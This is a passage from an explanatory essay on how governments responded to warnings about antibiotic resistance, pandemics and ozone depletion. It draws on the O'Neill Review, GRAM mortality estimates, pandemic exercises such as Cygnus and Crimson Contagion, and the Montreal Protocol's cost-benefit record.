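In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review antibiotic resistance worldwide. The O'Neill Review's final report, in 2016, recommended rapid tests to show whether a patient needed an antibiotic, national targets for reducing farm use, and a payment of about $1 billion for each valuable new antibiotic. It estimated the whole programme would cost up to $40 billion over ten years. Britain set a farm target and later changed how it paid for some antibiotics, but governments never created the global payments.

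The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on antimicrobial resistance in September 2016. Governments promised to write national plans but set no numerical targets. In a second declaration in 2024, they promised to reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030 (Ileyemi 2026, *WHO urges concrete action on antimicrobial resistance worldwide*). A draft of the second declaration also called for cutting antibiotic use in farming by at least 30%, but in the final text governments promised only to try to reduce it "meaningfully". Early climate targets weakened similarly as they passed from scientists to governments.

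### How many people resistance kills

O'Neill's best-known figure, published in December 2014, was that drug-resistant infections would kill 10 million people a year by 2050, up from about 700,000. It came from a scenario that the consultancy KPMG had modelled, covering three kinds of bacteria as well as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The scenario assumed that resistance would rise sharply and that the number of infections would double. In 2016 the researchers Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth objected that the data could not support a global estimate, partly because much of it came from bloodstream infections in European hospitals. The review gave no probability for its scenario, but politicians and journalists repeated the figure as a prediction.

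The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project (GRAM), led by researchers in Oxford and Seattle, has since produced much better estimates for bacteria. It counts a death as associated with resistance if a resistant infection contributed to it, and as caused by resistance only if the patient would have survived the same infection had the bacteria been treatable with the usual drugs.

| Year | Deaths caused by resistance | Deaths associated with resistance |
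|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.06 million | 4.78 million |
| 2019 | 1.27 million | 4.95 million |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |

The 2019 figures are from GRAM's 2022 study and the others are from its 2024 study, so small differences between 2019 and 2021 mean little. The 2024 study projected that resistance would cause 39.1 million deaths from 2025 to 2050. EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) gives the range as about 33 to 46 million.

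GRAM's forecast of 1.91 million deaths in 2050 is about a fifth of O'Neill's. The 8.22 million figure is closer to O'Neill's but includes many people whom a working drug would not have saved. The past trend is also less alarming than most of the warnings. Deaths caused by resistance rose by about 8% between 1990 and 2021 while the world's population grew by almost half, so the average person's risk fell. Vaccines, cleaner water and better care more than halved deaths among children under five, but deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. GRAM attributes the forecast rise mainly to ageing populations.

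The exaggerated forecast may have helped win attention, but the case for O'Neill's programme did not depend on it. At $4 billion a year, the programme would have cost about $35,000 per death prevented even if it had prevented only a tenth of the deaths that resistance caused in 2021. Rich countries routinely pay far more than that to save a life.

### Why people use too many antibiotics

Each prescription may help one patient, but it adds a little resistance for everyone, which makes overuse a collective action problem. Suppose a course of antibiotics is worth $20 to someone with a sore throat, and the resistance it creates will cost a million people $30 between them. The patient's share of that cost is a few thousandths of a cent, so taking the drug makes sense for the patient even though society loses $10. A doctor who refuses to prescribe it disappoints the patient, and the people who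 avoid a resistant infection as a result won't know that the doctor helped them.

Refusing to prescribe antibiotics is harder because a doctor often can't tell quickly whether bacteria or a virus caused an infection, and withholding treatment from someone who needs it can be fatal. This is why O'Neill emphasized rapid tests so strongly. A farmer who gives up preventive antibiotics while competitors keep using them may lose money, so rules that bind all farmers are easier to accept than appeals to individual restraint.

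Many people in poor countries die for lack of antibiotics, so reducing use everywhere would be a mistake. GRAM estimated that better treatment of severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. The difficulty is treating these patients while discouraging unnecessary use elsewhere.

### Why companies develop too few

New drugs could replace those that stop working, but most of the main classes of antibiotics date from before 1970, and many large companies have left the field. A company normally earns the most from a new drug by selling as much of it as possible, but doctors rightly reserve new antibiotics for infections that resist older drugs, which reduces sales.

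Suppose an antibiotic costs $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failed attempts. Doctors give it to 10,000 patients a year at $3,000 each, which brings in $30 million. Manufacturing, safety monitoring and other running costs take $20 million. That leaves the company $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years, and it never recovers the other $900 million. If doctors gave the drug to 500,000 patients a year, it would bring in $1.5 billion a year and easily repay the investment, but bacteria would become resistant to it much sooner.

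A subscription pays the company for making the drug available, however much of it doctors use. If governments together paid $120 million a year instead of paying per course, the company would have $100 million left after running costs and would break even in ten years. In practice it would need more, because investors also expect a return on money they invested years earlier. Extra sales would bring in nothing, so the company would have no reason to push for them.

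| Over ten years | Sales held in reserve | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| Running costs | $200 million | $200 million |
| Development cost | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Result | Loss of $900 million | Breaks even |

The American company Achaogen is an example of the problem. Regulators approved its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018, but the company sold less than $1 million worth in the rest of that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

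In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying up to £10 million a year each for two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, regardless of how much hospitals used. In 2024 the four nations of the UK opened a wider scheme that pays up to £20 million a year per drug. Britain is too small a market to support a new antibiotic alone. £10 million is about $13 million, a ninth of what the company in the example needs. But if the other G7 countries paid in proportion to their economies, the total would exceed $150 million.

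The United States could do most of this by itself. The PASTEUR Act, a bipartisan bill first introduced in 2020, would let the government sign contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion for each important new antibiotic. Three successive Congresses let the bill lapse, most recently in January 2025, and any version the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027. Critics worry that the government would overpay for drugs that barely improve on existing ones. That concern justifies tying payments to evidence that a drug helps patients whom other antibiotics cannot, but it is a weak reason to keep paying by volume.

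### What has worked

The European Union eventually went further than Swann. It banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1997 and four others in 1998, and ended all use of antibiotics as growth promoters by 2006. Denmark had already banned avoparcin, a close relative of the hospital drug vancomycin, in 1995. Over the next five years, the share of one common gut bacterium in Danish chickens that was resistant to these drugs fell from about 73% to 6%. Anderson had not been sure in 1965 that resistance would decline if farmers stopped using a drug. Resistance doesn't always fall so far, but the Danish result shows that late action can still reverse some of the resistance caused by overuse.

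Total farm use has also fallen, which Swann's ban did not achieve. After the O'Neill Review, the British government set a target of 50 milligrams of antibiotics per kilogram of livestock by 2018, compared with 62 in 2014. Farmers met it two years early, and by 2023 sales per kilogram had fallen by more than half. Sales in 25 European countries fell by about half between 2011 and 2022. Kirchhelle's figure of 337 tons for 2016 comes from partway through this decline. A numerical target, published sales figures and the threat of regulation seem to have reduced use more than decades of general advice did.

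### The UN targets in 2026

WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries now have a plan to deal with resistance, up from 79 in 2017. Far fewer have carried one out. CIDRAP's *WHO says countries need to ‘move from plans to delivery’* compares the survey's results with the UN targets.

| Measure | Target for 2030 | Latest figure |
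|---|---|---|
| Countries with funded plans | 60% | 22% |
| Countries with a national laboratory able to test for resistance in selected bacteria and fungi | 80% | 36% |

Governments filled in the survey themselves, so the true position may be worse. Only about 10% of national plans have adequate funding, according to a draft agreement for ministers described in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026). Just over half of countries told the WHO that they had systems to track antibiotic use and resistance, but fewer than one in five link the two, so many governments cannot tell whether their policies are working.

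To meet the target for deaths, the number would have to fall from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.5 million in 2030. The estimate for 2021 was almost halfway to the target, but the pandemic had temporarily reduced the spread of other infections. GRAM expects deaths to rise over the coming decades unless treatment improves. Fletcher also cites new research that found a steep increase in resistance among children with common infections in poorer countries.

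Money for the response is shrinking. The UN bodies that lead it have had their budgets cut, and the United States, once the WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. In 2025 Britain decided to stop funding the Fleming Fund, an aid programme that had paid for laboratories and surveillance in Africa and Asia. Ministers are due to meet in Abuja, Nigeria, from December 6 to 8, 2026, to discuss financing and accountability (Adebowale-Tambe, 2026, *What to expect as Nigeria hosts Africa's first global ministerial conference*). Under the draft agreement, they would recommit to the 2024 goals and include spending on resistance in their ordinary budgets.

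## Pandemic preparedness: plans that were written and not kept up

Antibiotic resistance kills people every year, but pandemics come at long and irregular intervals. New influenza viruses caused them in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and nearly all specialists expected another. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 87%, but the chance of one starting during a government's five-year term is only about 10%.

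Governments can prepare for a threat with a known date in one large effort, but a pandemic could start in any year, so they have to keep hospital plans, masks and trained staff ready all the time. Plans go out of date, masks expire and people change jobs, which makes keeping up these preparations the hardest step.

### Three warnings before COVID-19

The broadest warning came about three months before the outbreak, in the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019). The WHO and the World Bank had set up the board, made up of 15 political leaders and experts, in 2018. The report warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, figures based on a repeat of the 1918 influenza. The head of the WHO endorsed the report at its launch, calling the next influenza pandemic "a matter of when, not whether"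 and admitting that this was "not a new message" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

The board found that only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. Fifty-nine countries had written national action plans for health emergencies, but none had fully funded its plan. The G7 countries had promised at four separate meetings to help 76 countries prepare, but had not monitored whether they did so. The board called for seven actions, including that heads of government fund preparedness every year and put one senior person in charge, and that all countries agree on how to share virus samples and scarce medicines.

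The board set September 2020 as the date for checking progress, so its deadlines had not yet passed when COVID-19 arrived. But it had also reviewed the recommendations that earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Governments had had years to act on those, but had carried out many of them badly or not at all.

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed a pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. For four days, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza virus that tourists had carried home from China. The scenario forecast 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans in three years.

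According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and imports would run short because every country would be trying to buy them. The report recommended writing HHS's powers into policy, deciding in advance who would get scarce supplies, and considering more domestic manufacturing.

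The official in charge signed the report's covering message on December 9, 2019, and the report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case. The Trump administration had done little about the lessons, according to a New York Times report cited by HuffPost. That criticism is a little unfair, because nobody could have built a mask industry in five months. But the same problems had come up before. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 74 biological exercises that federal agencies held jointly from 2009 to 2019. The agencies did not routinely compare the results to find out why problems kept recurring.

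Britain had more than three years before COVID-19 to act on the results of Exercise Cygnus, its rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. In October 2016, over 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated outbreak that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, which officials finished in 2017 but did not publish until 2020, concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 pandemic. Local officials doubted that care homes could cope if hospitals moved patients into them to free beds.

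The report listed 22 lessons. *About Exercise Cygnus*, a statement by the health department (DHSC), says that the government accepted all the recommendations and took forward actions on every one. But an internal review from June 2020, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released, counted only eight lessons as fully addressed, with six partly addressed and eight still in progress. The position in January is unlikely to have been better.

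Officials had drafted an emergency bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. They had also written briefing papers on how hospitals and care services would handle a surge of patients, but not the detailed guidance that staff would use. The single overall plan, which the Cygnus report put first among its key lessons, was still unfinished when the virus arrived. Officials had paused work on it for Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. That choice was understandable, because a no-deal exit had a set date, unlike a pandemic. The worry about care homes also proved justified when English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into them in March and April 2020, many without a test.

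### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the "wrong pandemic" (The Independent, *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*). More than 235,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 by the end of 2023, and the Inquiry thought better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

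Britain had accepted the general warning. Influenza was at the top of the government's risk register, and the health service kept a large stockpile of antiviral drugs. But the national strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so planners concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) records a minister telling Parliament that Cygnus was never meant to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

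This assumption was reasonable for influenza, which people pass on within about three days, often too fast for contact tracers. The coronavirus took longer to pass on, and no antiviral drug worked against it at first, so testing, tracing and isolation were both more useful and more necessary. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says that the systems for all three had received too little attention.

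It was reasonable to prepare for influenza first, since it had caused every respiratory pandemic of the previous hundred years, but it was a mistake to treat everything else as minor. The 2017 edition of the risk register suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Yet SARS, a coronavirus, had killed almost 800 people worldwide in 2003, and health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in February 2016. Participants in that exercise asked for a study of South Korea's experience and a plan for quarantine, but little came of either request.

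A government that acts on the wrong version of a warning needs a different remedy from one that ignores the warning. More pressure on ministers would probably have produced more antivirals and a better influenza plan, but somebody had to question the scenario to correct it. The Inquiry found that advisers were prone to groupthink and that ministers rarely challenged them. It recommended bringing in outside critics, holding a national exercise at least every three years and creating an independent body for preparedness.

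But Britain also failed to finish preparations for care homes, protective equipment and extra hospital capacity, which would have helped in either an influenza or a coronavirus pandemic. Crimson Contagion was also an influenza exercise, and its findings about money and masks applied almost unchanged to COVID-19.

### Panic and neglect

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. After Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, the US Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. But regular federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, and those for hospitals fell from about $515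 million to $275 million, before adjusting for inflation.

Some governments also failed to maintain their mask stockpiles. The US shipped tens of millions of N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. After SARS killed 44 people in the Canadian province of Ontario in 2003, the province stored about 55 million N95 masks. By 2017 most of its emergency supplies had expired, and it had not bought enough to replace them.

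Governments have some justification for neglecting preparedness. They could save lives now by spending the money on malaria or safer childbirth instead of a pandemic that may be decades away, and the board itself expected most poor countries to put their limited development loans toward such immediate needs. Officials also remember the swine flu false alarm of 1976, and voters tend to reward disaster relief more than prevention.

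### What preparedness costs

The board estimated that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person a year, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated the need at $31.1 billion a year, including $10.5 billion in new international aid. The IMF estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024, enough to pay for more than 400 years of preparedness at the higher figure.

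That comparison overstates the benefit of preparedness, which would not have prevented the whole loss. If it prevented a tenth, or $1.38 trillion, the cost-loss rule would justify spending $31.1 billion a year when the yearly chance of such a pandemic exceeds about 2.3%. The world has had two on that scale in about a century, in 1918 and 2020, which suggests a yearly chance of around 2%. Counting only lost output, the spending would therefore fall just short of breaking even.

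Counting the lives saved changes the result. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the chance of such a pandemic is 2% a year and preparedness would also prevent a tenth of the deaths, it would save an average of 30,000 lives a year. After subtracting the output saved, each life would cost about $120,000, which is cheap by rich countries' standards. The assumed tenth is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody knows how much of the harm preparedness prevents.

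### Whether countries that looked ready did better

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on related matters such as their health systems. The United States came first and Britain second, but the average score was 40, and the Index concluded that no country was fully prepared. President Trump nevertheless displayed the ranking at a press conference in February 2020 as evidence that the United States was ready. British officials were similarly confident. VaccineNation's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change* quotes the Inquiry as describing a widespread assumption that Britain was "one of the best-prepared countries in the world".

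| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | About 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | About 1,100 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | 0.4 |

Striking results from a few countries prove little. Peru scored almost the same as Vietnam and had one of the highest death rates in the world. Studies of many countries have had mixed results. In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found that neither the Index nor the WHO's own evaluations predicted how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Other early studies found more deaths where scores were higher. But these comparisons were biased against rich countries, which score well but have older populations and count their dead more completely.

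In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) to correct for under-reporting, and also adjusted for age. With these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower death rates, even after accounting for income. They did not find this relationship when they repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and The Economist, which depend more on officially reported deaths.

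A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, adjusted for age, found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, above all, each other. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections.

Preparedness on paper probably helps somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to say how much. The Index mostly measures what a country could do, such as test for a virus or issue emergency orders. It cannot predict whether leaders will act promptly or the public will cooperate. The United States had some of the best laboratories in the world, but the first test kits from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and for weeks federal rules made it hard for other laboratories to use their own tests.

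### Places that had learned from SARS and MERS

South Korea's experience of MERS was recent and embarrassing. In 2015 one returning traveller started an outbreak in the country's hospitals that infected 186 people and killed 38. Parliament then gave health officials the power to trace contacts through phone and bank card records, and regulators gained a way to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. When MERS returned in 2018, the country contained it, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board cited this as a success in 2019. In late January 2020, when the country had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first about a week later.

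Taiwan, where SARS killed dozens of people in 2003, set up a permanent command centre for epidemics the next year. On December 31, 2019, it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan for symptoms. It reported seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

Both places used the period of alarm to pass laws and create institutions, which tend to outlast emergency budgets, while Ontario bought supplies, which need replacing every few years. But experience of an earlier outbreak was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response. New Zealand had barely encountered SARS and did well by closing its borders, which is easier for a remote island country. Hong Kong had suffered badly from SARS and kept COVID-19 deaths very low for two years, but about 9,000 people died there in early 2022, mostly older people who were not fully vaccinated.

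### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's member countries adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025. It cannot take effect until countries finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, along with the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO a fifth of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

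Negotiators have been unable to agree on the annex since July 2025 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). African countries insist that access to samples be tied to a share of the benefits. They have proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before using either. Some others argue that companies may obtain the genetic sequences anyway. African countries have good reason to be cautious, because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. In September 2026, several delegations agreed that there was no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

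After another round of talks in November, governments said they aimed to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even then, 60 countries would have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. *A World at Risk* had pointed out in 2019 that countries had a framework for sharing influenza viruses but none for other possible causes of a pandemic, and had asked them to work out options for one by September 2020.

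Governments have endorsed the warning again. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The July draft described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*).

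Funding remains far below the estimated need. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Fletcher, 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*). That is less than a twentieth of the $10.5 billion in new aid that the WHO and the World Bank estimated was needed each year.

At a summit in October, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The companies have an interest in larger government orders, but defence budgets could still suit preparedness better than health budgets do, because governments are used to paying for armies in years without a war.

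## Ozone depletion and Y2K: accepted warnings that led to timely action

Preparing for pandemics never ends, but replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone and repairing computers that misread the year 2000 were large jobs that people could finish. People did most of the work on both jobs in time to prevent most of the harm.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The main threat to this layer was CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and not poisonous.

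Their stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere over several years. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) and then with single oxygen atoms (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it destroys thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Bromine, from the halons in some fire extinguishers, does similar damage.

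Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps the air there so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into ones that destroy ozone once the sun returns.

### From a theory to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer in *Nature* in June 1974. They had not observed any loss of ozone. CFC makers called the theory unproven, but it got heavy press coverage and many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays. That made the sprays less profitable and weakened the industry's opposition to regulation. Pumps and other propellants were cheap replacements, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols. A few other countries did the same, but other uses of CFCs kept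 growing.

The warning then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984, with a better understanding of the chemistry, it estimated only 2 to 4%.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, which no model had predicted. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes the threat as far worse than scientists had forecast.

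Nobody yet knew what had caused the ozone hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, others thought winds were bringing in air with little ozone, and others suspected a natural effect of the solar cycle. The negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their calculations and relied on models of gradual worldwide loss. They signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, while research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile. Two weeks later, the mission's scientists announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest, which was strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole.

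The ozone hole must have made the negotiators more anxious, whether or not their models included it. But they did not wait for an explanation, and waiting would have been harmful because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

The Montreal Protocol was only a partial response at first, because halving CFC production would not have stopped chlorine from building up. Governments then tightened the limits twice in five years, whereas the early climate targets had weakened.

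| Year | Agreement | What industrialised countries promised on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, but no cuts |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | To halve production and use by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | London Amendment | To end both by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen revision | To end both by 1996 |

### Why the treaty held

A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments could limit the chemicals by regulating a few factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the more expensive substitutes. It had led the industry's resistance for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Exxon could not give up oil and gas as easily, because they were almost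 its whole business.

The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later had to stop exporting to them too. A country that stayed out would therefore lose foreign customers if it made CFCs, or suppliers if it bought them. These losses grew as more countries joined, and eventually every country did.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but India and China still wanted help with the cost. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for new equipment and training. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries could afford this because substitutes made the benefits large relative to the cost. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, a little over half of it new money,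 according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

The Montreal Protocol was designed to be revised. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to cut a listed chemical faster, and the decision binds them all without another round of ratification. This let governments start with a cut they could agree on in 1987 and strengthen it when the evidence showed that the problem was worse.

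### The ozone layer in 2026

Governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. In the 2022 scientific assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

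The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

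A loophole in the Montreal Protocol may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories convert into other products, because experts assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that their use would decline. Instead, their use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% leaks (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). If this continues, it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven (Reimann et al., 2026). Full recovery would then come around 2073, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*. Governments discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

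Some producers have also broken the rules. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas, was falling more slowly than it should, and they traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates the excess at about 13,000 tonnes a year and calculates that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would delay Antarctic recovery by well over a decade. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. The episode is mildly encouraging because outsiders could detect the cheating from air samples, without the cheaters' cooperation.

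### Why the payoffs differed from those for climate

The United States led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol ten years later. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later oversaw regulation in the Obama administration, attributed the difference mainly to the treaties' expected costs and benefits for the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008). He used estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency for ozone and from an economic model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

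| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | +$3,554 billion |
| The same cuts by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | +$1,352 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |

On these figures, each dollar Americans spent under the Montreal Protocol would return about $170, and each dollar under Kyoto about four cents. Most of the ozone benefit came from preventing skin cancer, including more than five million deaths among Americans by 2165. A total that runs so far into the future depends heavily on the discount rate and the value placed on a life. But even if the agency had overestimated the benefits by a factor of fifty, the United States would still have gained by acting alone.

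The middle row of the table is therefore the most important. For the United States, ozone was hardly a collective action problem, because the cuts paid for themselves even if no other country made any. The treaty increased the country's net benefit. Climate change is a true collective action problem. The people most at risk from it are also relatively poor, as Legal Planet points out, and cannot pay the wealthy emitters to stop.

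The comparison supports Sunstein's argument less well in other respects. The Kyoto figures are for a treaty that set no limits for developing countries, and they come from a model that assumed fairly modest damage from warming. A treaty that covered every large emitter would have looked much better. Sunstein also wrote that even ending all American and Chinese greenhouse gas emissions would not greatly reduce the problem. This is too pessimistic, since the two countries now produce more than 40% of the world's fossil CO2.

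In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, a reply to Sunstein, Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable here and argues that governments also act for other reasons. A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) likewise disputed that cost-benefit analysis explains Ronald Reagan's support for the Montreal Protocol. The timing partly supports the critics, because American negotiators were already seeking deep cuts in late 1986, months before White House economists weighed the costs and benefits. But some of Reagan's cabinet tried to reverse that position in 1987, and the economists' favourable conclusion helped preserve it.

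Britain's record helps test explanations based on national character. Orszag and Dinan note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain resisted limits on CFCs and later supported limits on greenhouse gases, the opposite of the American pattern. In the 1980s, Britain had a large CFC exporter, ICI, to protect. In the 1990s, its power companies were already replacing coal with cheaper gas, so cutting emissions cost the country little. Neither country was consistently greener, and each was more willing to act when action was cheap.

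### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even costly collective action can become easier if everyone knows exactly how much is needed to avoid disaster. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with groups of ten people playing for real money. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

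If everyone contributes 15 chips, which costs each player €6, the total just reaches 150. A player who contributes less would save at most €6 and lose €15, so nobody gains by cheating. The only difficulty is trusting the others to contribute their share.

In another version, the players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Once the pool was in that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the contributor, who also received the usual 5 cents from the chip. Most players at this stage had to pay €1 for a chip that returned 20 cents to them and €2 to the ten players together. Each player was therefore better off leaving the contributions to others, even though everyone would have been better off if all had contributed.

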